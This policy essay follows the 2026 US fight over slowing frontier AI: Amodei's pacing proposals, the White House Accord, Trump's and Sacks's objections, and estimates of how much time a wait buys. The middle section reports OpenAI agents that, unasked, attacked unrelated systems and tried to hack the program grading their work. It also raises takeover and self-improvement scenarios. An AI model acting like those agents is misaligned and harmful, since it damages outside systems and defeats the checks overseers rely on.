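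In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon's message would have been awkward for Anthropic to arrange, since it accused the company of recklessness.

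### Amodei's call to slow down

In June, Amodei still thought that rules stricter than testing should wait, writing that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". He had changed his mind by 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In it he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and he gave two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly, he wrote, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. METR's later assessment of Anthropic supports him, at least for his own company. METR found that progress had sped up and attributed most of the gain to AI's help.

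The other was an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Without being asked to, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

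The incident matters to the argument about proof because agents did unauthorised, though limited, harm to real systems. Critics of early regulation had complained that evidence for loss of control came from theory and contrived experiments. Amodei's own estimate is that the damage could grow to hundreds of billions of dollars. A sceptic could reply that companies will fix the fault now that they have seen it, as they did with aircraft and lifts. He would answer that AI is improving too quickly for companies to rely on fixing each fault after it appears.

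He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

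Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators working inside a company would also make it possible to check the other steps, since a promise to slow down means little if outsiders can't see what the company is doing.

Amodei still thought that the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense". The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or do much to deceive anyone, so using them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he argued, can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning led Bostrom to favour a late pause over an early one. It applies better to technical research than to law, because legislators could have used the three years since 2023 to work out how to test models and who should have the power to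 stop one, which would have left them less to do in a hurry now.

Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). This was a small change for Musk, who had supported SB 1047, and for Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Altman had also signed the statement, but OpenAI had opposed SB 1047.

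### Trump, Sacks and Huang

Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he went further in a series of social media posts. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", grouped them with the Russia investigation and climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

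Later that day Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, took a call from Trump during a live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over".

An argument about China lay behind the insults. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest for dominance between the two countries and thinks light regulation keeps America ahead. On this view, a slowdown would certainly do great harm, while the danger it would prevent is imaginary. The claim about harm is a serious argument, and Amodei accepts part of it. But the danger can't be imaginary, because the Hugging Face incident happened, and Trump's own order had treated AI hacking as a national security problem three months earlier.

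Sacks explained more fully why anyone would invent the danger. He had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In September he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", which they linked to the coming elections and to the threat that freely available models posed to the big companies. The record of who warned about AI and when, described earlier, is strong evidence against the claim that companies made up the danger.

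Trump and Sacks also gave reasons that are hard to reconcile. Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, while Sacks thinks the rules would help the large companies. If the rules would cripple the companies, it is hard to see why the companies would conspire to get them, and the obvious explanation is that the executives are worried. The rules could have both effects, since they could hurt every company but hurt small ones more. But then the large companies would need to gain more from weaker competition than they lost from going slower.

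Some officials had a simpler complaint. According to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), by late October lawmakers and people in the White House had come to see AI company leaders as a "monumental political liability". Whether or not they are right, executives who say their product may be catastrophic are a problem for the politicians who support them when an election is near and voters are angry about data centres.

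### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump had the companies sign a safety agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (On the same day Trump ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".) The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" on frontier models, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists them:

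- **Controls:** the company's own safety measures for its models.
- **Internal monitoring:** checks by the company on whether those measures work.
- **Independent audits:** reviews by evaluators from outside the company.
- **Board oversight:** supervision by directors, whom the Accord wants to be independent.

The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Congress did not pass it and no agency issued it as a regulation, so no official can fine a company for ignoring it or stop a release because an audit went badly. Under the Accord, companies decide how strict their controls are and what to do when an auditor objects. It mentions future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

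A state might make parts of the Accord enforceable sooner. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so California could sue a company that included the Accord's outside audits in its framework and then skipped them. But the Accord does not require companies to include the audits in their frameworks.

Amodei told reporters that the document was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the end of the matter, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump. Huang, who sat next to the president, said that "safety is how trust is earned". He meant that safety and innovation don't conflict, and any safety advocate could agree with that. But his argument assumes that companies supply safety because customers want it, which gives the government little to do. It also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, such as the owners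 of the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked.

The administration's actions became slightly more cautious in September, even as its rhetoric grew harsher. The Accord was more than it had been willing to ask for in 2025, and the use of outside auditors suggests that Trump did not think the danger was purely a hoax. His government also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised.

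### Amodei's five principles

By the end of November there were still no new federal laws. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei set out what he thought Congress should pass in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed five principles, most of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes and answers one by one:

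1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, must test each frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
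4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under these principles, the government could block training and internal use as well as public release. American laws up to 2025 mostly covered release, and SB 53 requires only a summary of the risks from internal use. A model that helps to build its successor can be dangerous before its release, so a law that applies only from release onward would not cover the process that worries Amodei most.

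Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. This is nearly the opposite of the preemption that accelerationists have sought. He also did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These positions make it harder to dismiss the plan as self-serving, since a company that only wanted convenient rules would ask for one national standard and immunity for complying.

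OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day by Altman and Greg Brockman, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman and Brockman want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, and warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Their proposal puts more of the burden of proof on developers than the bill Anthropic proposed in June, under which the government would have to find that a model posed an unacceptable risk, but it is less specific about who would judge the proof.

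Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was no way forward without regulation.

### What Anthropic did and how much time it gains

Anthropic adopted a shorter version of its own proposal. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and Amodei said the company might lengthen the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) saw the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

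The company also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks was precautionary and did not follow any safety or security incident. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

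Safety advocates quickly estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and his estimates come from its model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model, so the two sets of figures aren't independent.

| Measure | Estimated delay (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
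|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days after each new model | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |

A wait delays a company by less than its full length because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. Suppose each new model makes research 30 per cent faster than the one before. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model would do work that takes 46 days with the new one, so they would lose only 14 days. It would take nine such generations to lose about four months. The pretraining delay slows the company even less because it happens only once and other research continues.

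Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would not provide that much time. The value of an extra 126 days depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody can yet measure. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, an extra 126 days brings it down to 19.3 per cent. If research cuts it by half each year, the risk falls to about 16 per cent. Anthropic's commitment allows researchers to use the new model for safety work during the wait, which might bring the yearly reduction closer to half.

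The wait would slow research only a little at its present speed, but it would matter much more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If each model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, developers could build at most about six successive models a year, even if each took only an hour to build. A 14-day wait would allow 26. Amodei would apply the wait only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the rule would cover every incremental improvement.

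Häggström, who had also criticised Bostrom's model, was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have said 85 rather than 50. Lifland was more positive. He supported the first three principles and thought practising even a short wait had some value, but he wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate an international slowdown.

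### A ban, a speed limit and "regulatory capture"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September that was much closer to what Häggström wanted. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use.

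To write a ban of this kind, legislators have to define where superintelligence begins. A low threshold would prohibit useful products, while developers may cross a high one before anyone notices. Amodei made a similar point about recursive self-improvement, which he described as a spectrum from AI writing code to filter data to AI building its own successors without human understanding. He thinks no company should do the latter. A waiting period slows the whole process, so legislators can use a less exact definition, but they still have to specify which new models count.

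In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This is fairly close to Amodei's fourth principle, since both men want to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, but they differ on the rest. Sanders, who called AI a "national emergency" in early December, still wants a general pause. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

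Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. He said these measures would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build for themselves.

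Sacks is right about fixed costs, but the plan applies to frontier models and companies. A business that adapts a small model to sort its invoices would fall outside it unless legislators set the threshold very low. Sacks has a better case about a start-up that wants to reach the frontier, although anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an auditor. Safety advocates have also long warned that people can download small models and remove their safeguards, which creates pressure to widen the rules. If Congress widened them to cover small models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

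The speed limit is harder to explain as regulatory capture than the audits are, because it would most restrict whichever company had the best new model and give its rivals time to catch up.

Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for a law. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A law on the scale of Amodei's plan would therefore need either many Republican votes or a change of mind by the president.

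### Who changed position

The table sets out where the main participants stood by early December 2026.

| | What they expect of AI's capabilities | Who must prove what | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | Very fast progress, increasingly driven by AI itself | Developers must pass outside tests, and the government can block a model that is too risky | Expects faster progress than he did; moved from disclosure to binding rules, then to a slowdown |
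| **Altman** | Superintelligence that could exceed human control | Developers must prove their safeguards before each new threshold | Moved on proof; OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, mainly as a state law |
| **Hassabis and Musk** | Progress fast enough to justify slowing down | Both accept some early action, with few details | Little; both had supported warnings or rules before |
| **Coxon** | AI that could cause human extinction | Companies should not continue as they are on the strength of their own assurances | Left Anthropic and publicly criticised it |
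| **Trump** | A technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but no takeover | Those who warn of disaster; voluntary checks are enough | Harsher language, but more testing than in 2025 |
| **Sacks** | Mostly argues about motives and costs; in 2025 he saw no runaway progress | Those who want compulsory rules | None on compulsory rules; welcomed voluntary audits |
| **Huang** | Continued rapid innovation | Companies earn trust by being safe, without compulsion | No clear change |
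| **Sanders and Casar** | Superintelligence close enough to need a ban now | Nobody may build it, whatever safeguards they offer | Casar gave priority to a narrower ban |

Evidence changed people's views most about the specific risk it concerned. Mythos showed that AI could be dangerous at hacking, and even an accelerationist White House responded with reviews of models' hacking ability. The Hugging Face incident and the faster pace of research were evidence about loss of control, and they persuaded the heads of the companies where such things were happening but not the president. Company leaders may have been easier to persuade because they could see unreleased models and internal incident reports. Most of them had also worried about loss of control for years, so the new evidence changed their view of when to act more than of whether the danger was real.

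Few of the people in the table now dispute that AI is improving quickly. Trump thinks the technology is so important that whoever leads in it wins, and he vowed not to "stifle" it. His administration wants fast progress for much the same reason that Amodei fears it. Some researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, still expect AI to change the world slowly, but they weren't leading the fight in Washington.

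The participants disagree more about who should decide how fast to go. Trump wants the president to decide, while Sacks and Huang would leave most of the decision to the companies. Amodei wants independent evaluators and an agency with legal powers, partly because he doesn't think competing companies can be relied on to restrain themselves. Sanders and Casar want Congress to ban the most dangerous work. Many employees have less confidence in their own companies than the public positions suggest. VandeHei and Allen cite a November report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

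They also disagree about how much of its lead over China the United States should give up. Trump would give up none of it. Amodei thinks the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions, especially if Congress tightens controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any lead, so only an agreement with China could provide the time. Better estimates of the lead could bring Trump and Amodei somewhat closer but would do little to persuade Lifland, whose view depends mostly on how long alignment will take to solve.
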